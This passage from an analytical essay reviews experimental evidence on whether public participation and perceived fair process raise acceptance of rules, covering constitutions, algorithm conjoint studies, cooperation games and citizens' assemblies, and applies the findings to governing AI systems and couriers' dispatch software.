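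Neither getting everything they wanted nor getting nothing clearly changed people's support for the constitution. Support was slightly lower among people who got some of what they wanted, but the difference was only marginally significant. The researchers suggest that winning on some articles made the losses on others more obvious. If they are right, this is a problem for real consultations, which almost always give people some of what they want.

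People whose five choices all matched the constitution were less likely than the control group to say that it included their views, which is hard to believe. They may have forgotten their votes or not cared about an imaginary constitution. Either way, the experiment is a weak test of whether participation works when people care about the outcome.

The second experiment used a complete constitution, adapted from one that Iceland drafted with public input in 2011. In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, 1,299 people completed both rounds. One group commented on the draft, but their comments did not affect the revised version. Commenting had no consistent effect on support, which fell among Americans and rose among Canadians.

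Members of another group did not comment. In the second round, they read that tens of thousands of people had sent in suggestions, which staff had carefully summarised and the drafters had considered. They were not told that the suggestions had changed anything, and they saw the same revised text as everyone else. Even so, they supported the constitution more than the control group did.

The account of a fair process therefore raised support, while taking part did little. The evidence is limited because a similar account had no effect in the first experiment, and about half the original participants in the second experiment did not return. The account was also very flattering to the drafters. Comparing it with an equally flattering account of experts at work would show whether public participation mattered or whether people responded to signs of diligence.

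Studies of real constitutions give no clearer answer. Devra Moehler found that Ugandans who had taken part in making their country's constitution did not see it as more legitimate than other Ugandans did. Tofigh Maboudi and Ghazal Nadi found that Tunisians who had taken part were more supportive of theirs, but people who already supported it may have been more willing to take part.

### Acceptance without a right to rule

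If hearing about a fair process can raise support for a text that the public did not change, a company could consult its users, ignore their answers and still benefit. The users would think its rules more legitimate without having gained any influence over them. The legal scholar Richard Fallon distinguishes sociological legitimacy, the belief that an authority deserves support, from moral legitimacy, which requires that it actually deserve support. Experiments on acceptance can measure only the sociological kind.

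In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations use participation to make a project look fair without giving up any power. They also point out that people already take part in machine learning through their labour, often without knowing it. Meituan's couriers, for example, supply some of the data that trains its dispatch software, but this gives them no say in what the software is for.

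Judging a system by its users' behaviour has the same weakness. *Against acceptance as legitimacy* (2026), an article on the ethics of algorithmic management, notes that such systems are increasingly assessed by signs of acceptance such as continued use and compliance. Meituan's dispatch system would do very well by that standard, though its couriers may accept most orders only because they need the money.

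In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) start their philosophical argument from the fact that reasonable people disagree deeply about right and wrong. If experts could prove which rules were correct, they could use that proof to justify an AI system's restrictions. Since they can't, people who never agreed to the rules may have a legitimate complaint when a system enforces them. Giving everyone affected a say is meant to justify the rules politically without such a proof.

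Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument concerns coercion. Suppose a person's AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developers consider it wrong. Whether the refusal is coercive depends on what else the person can do. Someone who can easily use a different assistant or go to a shop is no more coerced than a customer whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. But if everyone had to shop through that assistant, its developers would be imposing their values on people who could not avoid them.

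On this view, the case for giving people a say depends on how easily they can leave, which a satisfaction survey would not measure. The case may be stronger for a courier in a city with one dominant platform than for a chatbot user with several good alternatives. It would also be stronger for chatbot users if all the leading chatbots refused the same requests. Steingrüber and Baum therefore recommend preventing monopolies and keeping differently designed systems available, which would reduce coercion whether or not anyone consulted the public.

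Even where people can't leave, the case for public participation has two problems. Any democratic procedure rests on values, such as equal votes, that some of the people affected might reject. Also, everyone may agree only on rules too vague to settle difficult cases. If the developer then fills in the details alone, it is imposing its values again. The constitution that Anthropic drew from public statements had this weakness because it left out most of the divisive issues.

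Experts might also be able to justify a rule without asking the public, by using a method designed for moral uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum mention one that weighs each moral view by how likely it is to be correct:

expected choiceworthiness = sum of (probability that a view is correct × value of the action on that view)

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that buying meat is seriously wrong, with a value of −100, and a 70% chance that it is harmless and gives the buyer some pleasure, with a value of 10. Buying meat then scores 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 10 = −23. Refusing scores 0, so the assistant should refuse, even though the expert thinks buying meat is probably harmless. Many users would find this infuriating. They could also reasonably ask who chose the numbers, so the method may only shift the disagreement to what the numbers should be.

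Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and they favour combining the two. They also note that a procedure can be democratic in name only, depending on how it turns people's input into rules. If a real say is what justifies a restriction, then a company that consults people but ignores their input has not justified the restriction, even if the consultation raises acceptance.

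### Why perceived fairness still matters

Perceived fairness still has value, because even a well-justified rule fails if people ignore it. An authority that had to force every decision on the losers would spend much of its effort on enforcement. Despite their doubts about procedures, the Swedish researchers call agreement on how to decide a civilised way to settle disputes that some people have to lose. A constitution especially depends on such agreement, because the people and institutions it binds follow it largely by choice. South Africa's constitution, drafted in the 1990s with extensive public involvement, has kept wide support through severe political crises, though we can't tell from one country how much that involvement contributed.

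Many AI rules also depend on willing cooperation. A delivery company can't watch its couriers at every junction, and chatbot users can keep rewording a refused request until one version works. If a fair process persuades even a few more couriers or users to cooperate, other couriers, pedestrians and users may benefit. A company that has listened sincerely therefore has good reason to show people that it has, since they can't respond to a fair process they don't know about.

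Gaining this cooperation without misleading anyone is difficult. One safeguard would be to tell people exactly how much their input changed and then measure acceptance again. Support that depended on a false impression of influence should fall, while support based on sincere listening or a good explanation might survive. The experiments on constitutions could easily have included this test by telling some participants at the end that the drafters had not adopted any of the public's suggestions. An AI company could also run it by listing the requests it had accepted and refused, and showing the list to a random half of its users before publishing it to everyone.

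## How much does the public care whether an algorithm was designed with outside involvement?

Most people affected by an algorithm will never help design it, but they may hear that others did. Researchers can test whether this matters by describing algorithms developed in different ways to respondents who took no part in developing them. Asking respondents directly how much they value outside involvement would reveal little, because they can call it very important without giving up anything else. Many researchers therefore use a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary.

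### How choices become weights

Suppose a city is choosing between two programs that predict burglaries. Residents helped design program A, which predicts 10 of every 100 burglaries. Program B predicts 14, but its makers consulted nobody. Someone who picks B gives up residents' involvement for four more correct predictions. Researchers can estimate how much each feature matters to people by collecting thousands of such choices between different pairs of programs.

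The calculation is simplest when two programs differ in only one respect:

weight = ln(share choosing the program with the feature ÷ share choosing the other)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which makes the weight zero if people split evenly. Suppose 61% choose the program that residents helped to design when both predict equally many burglaries. Suppose also that 68% choose the better predictor when it catches five more in every 100 and the programs are otherwise the same. Then:

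weight of involvement = ln(61 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.45

weight of one extra burglary predicted = ln(68 ÷ 32) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.15

Dividing 0.45 by 0.15 shows that involvement is worth about three extra burglaries predicted in every 100. Program B offers four, so it should win narrowly:

share choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(4 × 0.15 − 0.45)) ≈ 46%

In a real experiment, several features vary at once, and software estimates the weights that best fit everyone's choices. This basic version assumes the weights add up, so involvement is worth as much in a poor program as in a good one.

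Other researchers report how much a feature changes the probability that people choose an option, rather than the feature's weight. Democratic Audit's *Why it's not just about the outcome* (2018) describes an experiment on public commissions that did this. People were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission that overran its budget by 0–10% than one that overran by 20–30%. They also preferred elected representatives to independent experts, but this affected their choices less.

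In an average, a small group with strong views can outweigh a majority with weak ones. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) describes this problem in *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care*, a plan for a British conjoint experiment. For example, if 10 people in 100 always choose the program with outside involvement and the other 90 choose it 48% of the time, about 53 choices in 100 favour involvement, although most people lean slightly against it. The 10 might be the people most exposed to the algorithm, whose acceptance matters most.

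### Trading involvement for detection

The most direct evidence comes from two conjoint studies in Germany with more than 3,000 people, drawn to match the population by age, gender and region. In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception*, König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) asked each person to choose ten times between two versions of an algorithm and no algorithm. The first study concerned software that predicts burglaries to guide police patrols. The second added software that predicts who will develop skin cancer.

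The versions differed in four ways:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder involvement | None; stakeholders give their opinions; stakeholders give their consent |
| Transparency | Only the developer knows how it works; the organisation using it also knows; independent experts test it |
| Share of real cases detected | 5%, 10% or 15% (or 85%, 90% or 95% for some people in the second study) |
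| Yearly cost per household | €6, €12 or €18 |

Involvement made people more likely to choose an algorithm, but detection mattered much more. In the first study, each extra percentage point of detection had a weight of about 0.15, as in the example above. Letting the police see how the software worked was worth as much as 4.5 extra percentage points of detection. In the second study, this transparency was worth about 4 points when detection rates were low and just over 6 when they were high. Involvement counted for less than transparency, so it was worth roughly these amounts at most. On average, people would have accepted an algorithm designed without outside involvement if it detected a few more cases in every 100.

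König and colleagues call such gains in accuracy small, which is debatable. Correctly predicting 9 burglaries per 100 instead of 5 is a gain of only 4 percentage points, but it means 80% more correct predictions. If skin cancer software detects 91 cases in 100 instead of 85, it misses 9 people instead of 15. Someone can value involvement a good deal and still be unwilling to give up that much accuracy for it.

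The comparison also depends on the levels the researchers chose. Raising detection from 5% to 15% adds 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 to an algorithm's appeal, more than twice what transparency adds. If the options had been 5%, 6% and 7%, detection could have added only 0.3, and transparency would have looked more important. The exchange rate between features is therefore more informative than their ranking.

Even the rate at which people trade accuracy for other features may not be stable. People who saw cancer software with detection rates of 5–15% were no more likely to reject it than people who saw rates of 85–95%, even though the less accurate software would miss at least 85 of every 100 cancers. They seem to have compared the options with each other rather than against a fixed standard.

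Consultation did about as well as consent, although only consent amounts to a veto. This resembles the forecasting experiments, where people wanted some control over a model but cared little how much. Respondents may also have noticed only whether there was any involvement. Similarly, they gave no more credit for transparency when independent experts had thoroughly tested the software than when the police knew roughly how their own software worked. A company that cared only about public approval would therefore have little reason to offer a veto rather than a consultation.

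The choices also left out false alarms, which involvement might reduce. The detection rate measures how many real burglaries the software predicts, but not how often it sends police to streets where nothing happens. Residents of heavily patrolled streets might want a say mainly because of those false alarms. Bogiatzis-Gibbons plans an experiment that varies both kinds of error, by changing how many at-risk children a program would find and how many safe families it would spare an investigation. It also covers transparency and the social worker's role, but not outside involvement.

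How researchers describe accuracy can change the result too. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that accuracy had the largest effect in experiments on visas, parking permits and medical diagnosis. In another medical experiment, human involvement and explanations mattered more than accuracy. That experiment described accuracy only in phrases such as "somewhat better" than a doctor, which may have made accuracy seem less important than if it had been given as a number.

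In *Algorithms in the public sector*, Wenzelburger, König and colleagues found that acceptance depended much more on trust in the organisation using the algorithm, and on how important the problem was to people personally, than on the algorithm's performance. This is compatible with the conjoint results, because the organisation and the problem stayed the same for each respondent while the software varied. If involvement gradually made people trust the police more, it could raise acceptance in a way that ten quick choices between programs would not detect.

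### Safeguards in one's own case

People can also have a say in their own case through a hearing, and Americans seem to value this when government uses algorithms. Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, showed each of 1,213 US adults five proposals for using an algorithm in a government programme. They varied nine features of the proposals at random and asked people to judge whether each proposal was acceptable, fair and efficient.

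Proposals were more acceptable if the people affected would receive notice, an explanation and the option of a hearing, and if a human took part in the decision. Haim and Yogev had predicted that stakeholder engagement would also help, but their summary of the results does not list it among the features that raised acceptability. That omission doesn't show that engagement had no effect. The four listed features all concern how the system treats an individual rather than who shaped its rules. The area of government mattered most for acceptability and fairness, while accuracy mattered most for efficiency.

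Respondents may prefer these safeguards because they can imagine needing them. Anyone might want to challenge a wrong decision about their benefits, but few expect to be asked to help design the software. A hearing, like adjusting a forecast, can also correct a particular mistake.

Some safeguards, however, can make algorithmic decisions seem less legitimate. In Martin and Waldman's nine surveys, each with 384 to 538 participants, people rated the legitimacy of companies' algorithmic decisions on a scale from −100 to 100. One survey described only the type of decision and a safeguard. Compared with only notifying people that a computer had decided, offering an appeal raised the rating by 4.5 points. An annual audit by an outside firm lowered it by 3 points, a professional hired to oversee the decisions by 6.5, and an impact assessment by 6.6.

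Mentioning safeguards may even have lowered ratings. The average rating was 25.5 in a survey that described only the decisions and 18.6 in the one that added safeguards. If the five safeguards appeared equally often, decisions with an appeal averaged about 25, so offering an appeal did no better than mentioning no safeguards. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different people. One plausible reason for the drop is that telling people auditors check an algorithm for bias may make them suspect it is biased. News that a company had invited the public to help fix its algorithm could have the same effect.

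These results partly conflict with Haim and Yogev's finding that human involvement made algorithms more acceptable. A person who helps decide a case may seem more useful than a professional whom the company pays to oversee the system. People may also expect more of a government than of a company that recommends music or chooses adverts, two of the decisions in Martin and Waldman's surveys.

Outcomes had a much larger effect than safeguards. Without a safeguard, ratings averaged 33 for decisions with a good outcome and −4 for those with a bad one. An appeal raised the average for bad outcomes to 18 but barely changed it for good ones. The outcome mattered most for minor decisions. A bad outcome lowered ratings by about 60 points for adverts and music, compared with 27 for hiring and insurance, perhaps because people expect a computer to get easy things right. A chatbot's refusal of a harmless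 request might annoy people for the same reason.

None of the nine surveys described an algorithm that outsiders had helped to design, but they suggest that outsiders could make a difference by influencing which inputs it uses. People rated a decision 35 points lower when they learned that it had depended partly on the day of the week than when it had depended on online activity. Race lowered the rating by 47 points. Members of the public who reviewed an algorithm's inputs would probably object to both, and removing them could do far more for the algorithm's legitimacy than announcing that the public had taken part.

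### When the algorithm judges the respondent

People who read about a stranger's insurance claim have nothing at stake. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, used a decision that appeared to affect the participants themselves. They told 579 workers on the task website Mechanical Turk that the site was testing an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to exclusive and often better-paid work. Each worker read how the organisation had developed the algorithm, submitted their worker ID and was told whether they had passed. The researchers chose the results at random and told the workers so afterwards.

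Workers who failed rated the algorithm's fairness 1.04 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who passed, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Failing had a clear effect even on workers who had expected to fail. Learning that the algorithm made more errors for some groups, such as women and older people, lowered the rating by 0.4 points, less than half the effect of failing.

The development process made almost no difference on average. The descriptions varied who had designed the algorithm, how much the organisation published about it, whether it used machine learning or experts' rules, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. The share of the variation in fairness ratings that a statistical model explains, called R², shows how little this added:

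R² with outcome, bias and workers' expectations = 0.182

R² after adding the development process = 0.190

contribution of the development process = 0.008, or 0.8%

Bias lowered fairness ratings by about a point when an outside company had built the algorithm, but hardly at all when the organisation's own computer scientists had built it, with or without other staff. When the algorithm was unbiased, workers rated the outside company's version slightly higher. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so who designed the algorithm seemed not to matter on average. If public involvement works the same way, it might help little when a system works well and more when it has visible faults.

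That remains a guess, because no version of the design team included the workers whom the algorithm would judge. A team of computer scientists and other Mechanical Turk staff came closest, but staff work for the organisation and might not share the workers' interests. It would have been easy to add a version that workers had helped to build, and this would have tested whether people who fail accept the result more readily when others in their position shaped the process.

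### Whom people trust with powerful AI

Questions about a single algorithm may not capture a broader wish for outside control. In RAND's March and April 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults about the most capable AI systems, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and oversight at 6 or higher out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*).

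People agreed much less on who should be in charge. Respondents said whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Of those who picked another option, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

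Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people who chose it may have distrusted everyone on the list or wanted an option that wasn't on it, such as a panel of citizens. The survey offered no form of public participation, so it can't show how many would have chosen one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment in several countries, doesn't test public participation either. It varies the aims of AI regulation, whether public or private bodies carry it out, and whether it is national or international.

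The popularity of partnerships is still some evidence that people don't want any one organisation to have sole control. People who rated monitoring as more important were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership, with the odds of choosing it over "none of the above" about 23% higher for each extra point out of 10. But a partnership of governments or companies can check its members' power without consulting the public. Managing a system is also different from writing its rules, and people might want experts to manage it and citizens to help write the rules.

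### From stated choices to compliance

A preference for one algorithm over another does not show whether someone would follow its decisions. Some algorithms give people little to follow. For example, a resident who supports burglary software has nothing to obey when police patrol the next street. But skin cancer software helps only if the people it flags come in for a check. Someone might choose the most accurate program in a survey and later ignore its letter out of fear, or choose no algorithm and still go for a check.

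Surveys may also exaggerate how much people care. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that people consistently say they would pay more for things than they really do, perhaps especially for things that benefit everyone. Involvement in designing a public algorithm is a benefit of that kind. Conjoint experiments reduce the problem by making people weigh trade-offs, but the trade-offs are hypothetical, and the German respondents did not have to pay the €18 or live with the undetected burglaries.

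There is some evidence that people's answers in conjoint experiments match their real decisions. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites work by Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto (2015), who found that features of immigrants had similar effects on survey answers and on real-world decisions. That supports using conjoint experiments to predict how people would vote on an algorithm. Obeying an algorithm is different from voting on one, because it also depends on habit, penalties and what other people do.

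The German respondents also chose between algorithms before either had affected them, when it makes sense to care mainly about performance. König and colleagues acknowledge that people whom an algorithm has harmed might care more about process, as procedural justice theory predicts. Wang and colleagues' experiment gives little support for this, since workers who failed responded no more strongly to the development process than those who passed. But the experiment did not include a process in which people like them had a say.

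A health service could connect the two kinds of evidence at little cost. It could develop skin cancer software with patients, then mention their role in a random half of the letters inviting people for a check. If attendance were the same in both halves, the preference for involvement that people express in surveys would have little practical value for compliance. If attendance were higher among people who read about the patients' role, involving patients could be worthwhile even though people would trade it for a few points of accuracy.

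## Do people who took no part accept rules made by others like them?

Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot or rides for a delivery platform will be subject to rules that other people wrote, however widely the company consults. Even a rule that every courier voted on will soon apply to couriers who joined after the vote. The surveys about burglary and cancer software show that outsiders like the idea of involvement, at least until it reduces accuracy. An experiment in Bonn tested whether outsiders also behave differently under a rule that others had voted for.

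### Inheriting a rule

In *Inherited Institutions*, Langenbach and Tausch (2017) recruited 300 people, mostly students, to play the common-pot game that Tyran and Feld had used in St. Gallen. Participants again played in groups of three with the mild fine.

Half of the groups played first. Some of them voted on whether to have the fine, and a lottery decided for the rest. Each of the later groups then inherited the arrangement of one earlier group. The inheritors learned whether a vote or a lottery had settled the matter, and which side had won any vote, but not how much the earlier group had contributed. These are the average contributions, out of a possible 20 points:

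| | Earlier groups | Groups that inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, adopted by vote | 14.33 | 10.94 |
| Fine, imposed by lottery | 10.05 | 10.45 |
| No fine, voted down | 4.03 | 4.70 |
| No fine, ruled out by lottery | 8.10 | 7.93 |

Among the earlier groups, a vote for the fine went with 4.3 more points than a lottery. Part of that gap is selection, because supporters of the fine contributed more than opponents (15.83 points against 9.83) and made up three quarters of the groups that adopted it, but only 53% of all voters. Reweighting them, as Dal Bó and colleagues did with the Brown data, gives:

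0.526 × 15.83 + 0.474 × 9.83 ≈ 12.99

democracy effect = 12.99 − 10.05 ≈ 2.9 points

Among the inheritors, the gap was only 0.5 points (p = .85). Selection can't have affected this figure, since none of them had voted.

Inheritors contributed 3.2 points less when their predecessors had voted against the fine than when a lottery had ruled it out. In the earlier groups, the difference was 4.1 points. The evidence for the drop among inheritors is borderline (p = .045), and the 2019 journal version of *Inherited Institutions* describes it as marginal.

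The inheritors' democracy effect was estimated at 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so it could have been as large as the first group's. The inheritors contributed less under a voted fine than the voters did, but that difference wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .077).

Players' expectations help explain the pattern. People in the earlier groups that had adopted the fine expected their two partners to contribute more than people under an imposed fine did (17.9 points in total against 13.4), and players who expected more also gave more. For inheritors the difference was smaller and could be due to chance (15.0 against 13.2). This makes sense, because a vote by three strangers reveals little about how two other strangers will behave. But it doesn't explain why a vote against the fine still mattered. Langenbach and Tausch cite evidence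 that people pay more attention to bad news than to good news, including an earlier experiment in which hearing about uncooperative groups reduced contributions while hearing about cooperative ones did not raise them.

The inheritors were clearly more satisfied with how their predecessors had decided when they had voted for the fine than when a lottery had settled it, but they contributed about the same in both cases. A survey of these players would have suggested that the vote made the rule more legitimate, and a company relying on such a survey might wrongly expect more compliance.

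Real newcomers usually get more information than these players did. A courier who joins a platform can see whether colleagues stop at red lights. If a vote had made the first couriers more law-abiding, the newcomer might copy them without knowing about the vote, and the habit could continue after all the voters had left. Langenbach and Tausch deliberately ruled this out by keeping the generations apart and hiding past contributions. They also had each group play only once, so a small effect could not grow.

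### Rules chosen by a representative

In organisations, one person often decides for the group. An experiment at Hamburg University tested whether it matters how that person is chosen. Its 280 participants, nearly all students, played the prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, and a leader from each group decided whether to add a fine like the one at Brown. Half of the groups elected their leader after ten rounds, and a lottery picked the leader in the other half. As at Brown, the computer sometimes ignored the decision and imposed or withheld the fine at random. Everyone learned what the leader had wanted, even when the computer ignored it, so all the groups got the same kind of information from the leader's choice.

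Cooperation rates in the first round after the decision were:

| | Leader chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine | Leader declined the fine | Computer withheld the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | 85% | 69% | 25% | 56% |
| Leader picked by lottery | 80% | 80% | 33% | 68% |

With the data reweighted for differences between supporters and opponents, an elected leader's choice of the fine raised cooperation by 14 points (p = .08), while the same choice by a leader picked by lottery raised it by less than one point. Earlier experiments with representatives had found no gain. In this experiment, people who had voted for a losing candidate responded about as well as those whose candidate won. The elected leaders had cooperated less than other players before the election, so a good example on their part doesn't explain the response.

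The study's main figure for elected leaders is a "democracy premium" of 47 points, but about two thirds of that comes from low cooperation in groups whose leader rejected the fine. The Bonn experiment showed the same imbalance. A company that lets representatives decide on a rule therefore risks a public refusal, which may leave people less cooperative than if nobody had proposed the rule.

Choosing a leader by lot did not increase cooperation, but this is weak evidence against having randomly chosen citizens write rules for AI. The difference between elected and lottery leaders was about 14 points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so it may be due to chance. In the Tilburg experiment, groups under a permanent leader chosen by lot contributed at least as much as groups that voted. A single student picked by a computer is also very different from a hundred citizens who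 spend several weekends hearing from experts.

Elections can also reduce cooperation over time. Langenbach and Tausch cite an experiment in which groups either elected the person who punished free riders or had one assigned. Elected punishers were more lenient. Cooperation started higher under them but eventually fell below the level in groups with an assigned punisher.

### When a citizens' assembly advises

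Mini-publics depend on outsiders' acceptance more than most institutions do, because their members are few and unelected. For a long time, researchers mainly studied the members. Van der Does and Jacquet (2021), in *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, reviewed 60 studies published between 1999 and 2018 for lasting effects on members and any effects on the wider public. They found some consistent signs that mini-publics can affect people who don't take part, but judged most of the evidence tentative.

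A later experiment concentrated on outsiders who lose. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether Ireland should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week. Participants then read an account of how the country had decided. In some versions a citizens' assembly had advised first, and either parliament or a referendum made the final decision. That decision always went against the participant. The study's estimates imply these average ratings, on scales from 0 to 10:

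| | Fairness, parliament decided | Fairness, referendum decided | Acceptance, parliament decided | Acceptance, referendum decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assembly | 4.7 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Assembly advised, advice followed | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Assembly advised, advice overruled | 5.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

On average, an assembly whose advice was followed raised acceptance by 0.58 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. An assembly that the final decision-maker overruled made no clear difference to acceptance, though it raised perceived fairness a little. A referendum raised acceptance by 1.17 points, twice as much as an assembly whose advice was followed. Its effect was also far larger than that of the referendum in the Swedish begging experiment, perhaps because the Irish vote in referendums often and are used to living with the results.

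People were no less accepting of a decision that overruled the assembly than of one made without an assembly. But this was a single decision, and Germann and colleagues warn that repeatedly ignoring assemblies might cause a backlash. The French government, for example, rejected 53% of the recommendations from the country's Citizens' Convention for Climate and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%.

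The assembly changed ratings only among people with little trust in politicians. If this carries over to AI, an assembly would improve ratings most among users who distrust the company, provided they believed the company hadn't chosen the members or the agenda.

The experiment probably overstates somewhat how much assemblies raise acceptance. Before reading the account, all participants learned what a citizens' assembly is and that the government could consult one. Those in the "no assembly" group therefore knew that parliament had skipped this step, which most people would never notice in real life. Participants also only rated their acceptance of an imaginary decision, so the experiment did not test compliance.

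### Awareness, likeness and agreement

Many outsiders never hear of an assembly, even a famous one. Ireland's assemblies helped legalise abortion and same-sex marriage, but only about 60% of the study's participants had heard of the best-known one. Even after reading the account, 22% of people couldn't say whether an assembly had been involved. An AI company's consultation gets far less publicity. If a quarter of users heard of one and it raised their acceptance by 0.58 points, the average across all users would rise by less than 0.15.

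Learning more about how a citizens' assembly works seems to add little to people's trust in it. The American states of Oregon, California and Massachusetts have tried the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel of citizens studies a ballot measure and writes a one-page analysis for voters. Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, surveyed people in all three states in 2018. Only 25% trusted such a body to make decisions for the wider public, 39% did not, and the rest were unsure. In California, they randomly varied how they described the panel to 554 people. Some read that a lottery had chosen its members, that it had met for four days, or that it had heard from independent experts or from both sides. None of these details made the panel seem more legitimate, and one result suggested that reading about testimony from both sides reduced trust.

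Showing people what an assembly concluded, and why, may build more trust than describing how it was run. *Public trust in advisory mini-publics* (Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,992 Finns about a real citizens' jury that had advised the environment ministry on climate policy. Reading the jury's recommendations and reasons raised trust in the jury. Reading about who organised it, how it chose members and what they learned did not raise overall trust, although learning about random selection improved some aspects of trust. A company that has consulted the public might therefore do better to publish the participants' reasoning than a description of its sampling method. The jury findings agree with the experiment on workplace policies, in which hearing other people's views raised losers' trust more than giving an interview did.

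The effect of likeness is less clear. Himmelroos and colleagues describe surveys in British Columbia and Northern Ireland in which people who thought an assembly included "people like me" trusted it more. In British Columbia this was especially true of people with populist attitudes. Others were more willing to follow the assembly if they thought its members had become experts on the subject. These are correlations, and people who already like an assembly may be more likely to think its members are like them. When researchers in the United States randomly varied whether a citizens' body was drawn by lot or made up of volunteers, its perceived legitimacy hardly changed.

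Another Irish experiment, with 1,308 residents, varied the assembly's make-up. It used the same basic income proposal, and every participant was again on the losing side. An assembly that closely mirrored the population raised both perceived fairness and acceptance by about 0.6 standard deviations. The gain shrank by half or more when the assembly had 5 percentage points too many graduates or 5 points too many people who had initially disagreed with the participant, and it disappeared with 20 points too many of the latter.

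Graduates were no happier than anyone else with an assembly that had too many graduates. They apparently wanted it to resemble the country rather than themselves. The experiment can't show whether people would be happier with an assembly that had too many members who shared their opinions, because the extra members always disagreed with the participant.

Deviations of this size are normal. Only 3% of people invited to Belgium's G1000 assembly agreed to come, and 7% of those invited to British Columbia's. The screening for the exercise behind the public's AI constitution almost certainly left it with too many people who were interested in the technology. If a company described its participants honestly, it could therefore miss out on much of the acceptance it hoped to gain. Vaguely claiming that they were "representative" would gain acceptance by misleading people.

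The first Irish experiment suggests that agreement with an assembly's recommendation doesn't explain why outsiders support it. Every participant lost, in that parliament decided against what they wanted. Acceptance rose when the assembly had given parliament the same advice, but not when it had taken the participant's side and been overruled. Changed minds don't explain the rise either, because participants switched sides equally often in every version of the experiment. Perhaps people find a defeat easier to take when ordinary citizens have studied the question and reached the same conclusion as parliament. But people may also value seeing an assembly's advice followed, and the design can't separate the two explanations.

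An assembly may also influence people who don't consider it legitimate. Már and Gastil found that the one-page analyses improved voters' knowledge and could change their votes, largely regardless of how much they trusted such panels. But *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (2023), a larger test by Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, found bigger gains in knowledge among people with more faith in deliberation. In both cases, the panel gave people reasons they could judge for themselves. A clear explanation of why a chatbot refuses certain requests might influence users in the same way, even if they don't care who wrote it.

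### Assemblies for AI

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for using such bodies. Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, later summed up the plan in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. People would deliberate face to face in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly, ideally combined with local referendums. The Irish results support adding referendums, which did more for acceptance there than the assembly did. But Landemore now thinks there may not be time for the full process.

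The latest version of the proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), has a narrower purpose. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development that is independent of AI companies and governments and reflects humanity's diversity. Earlier that month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed that development should slow down. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies can't slow down alone, because each fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

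They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan, while any of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 10 to each country, slowing down alone is worth 0, and racing is worth 6 whatever the other does. If a country thinks the other will slow down with probability p, slowing down pays only if

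10p > 6

so it must be more than 60% confident. Nobody needs a world government to force the countries to slow down, on this view, but each needs assurance about the other. Landemore and Tang say that this takes verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Inspectors whom the companies engage, and who apply limits that the companies set, can't reassure a rival government.

The Brown game with the fine has the same structure, and a vote did help its players cooperate, but they had voted on their own rule. Governments that receive a global assembly's advice are more like the inheritors in Bonn, who learned that others had voted for the fine and did not become clearly more confident in their partners. An assembly's call for a slowdown would show what its members want, but each government needs to know what the other will do, so verification would have to provide most of the assurance.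 The assembly could still help by making it politically damaging for a government to be seen racing, though none of these experiments tested that. Asking the assembly is also risky, because the results from Bonn and Hamburg suggest that if it rejected a slowdown, cooperation could fall below where it would have been without a decision.

Other advocates care less about binding anyone. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become a central part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it began designing a toolkit for local assemblies. It mainly argues that deliberation brings together people's knowledge and values, so decisions will take account of how AI affects different communities.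 That could be true even if people outside the assemblies never hear of them. If the campaign also hopes to make the public more willing to accept AI rules, the Irish evidence suggests that it should first get governments to commit to acting on the assemblies' recommendations.

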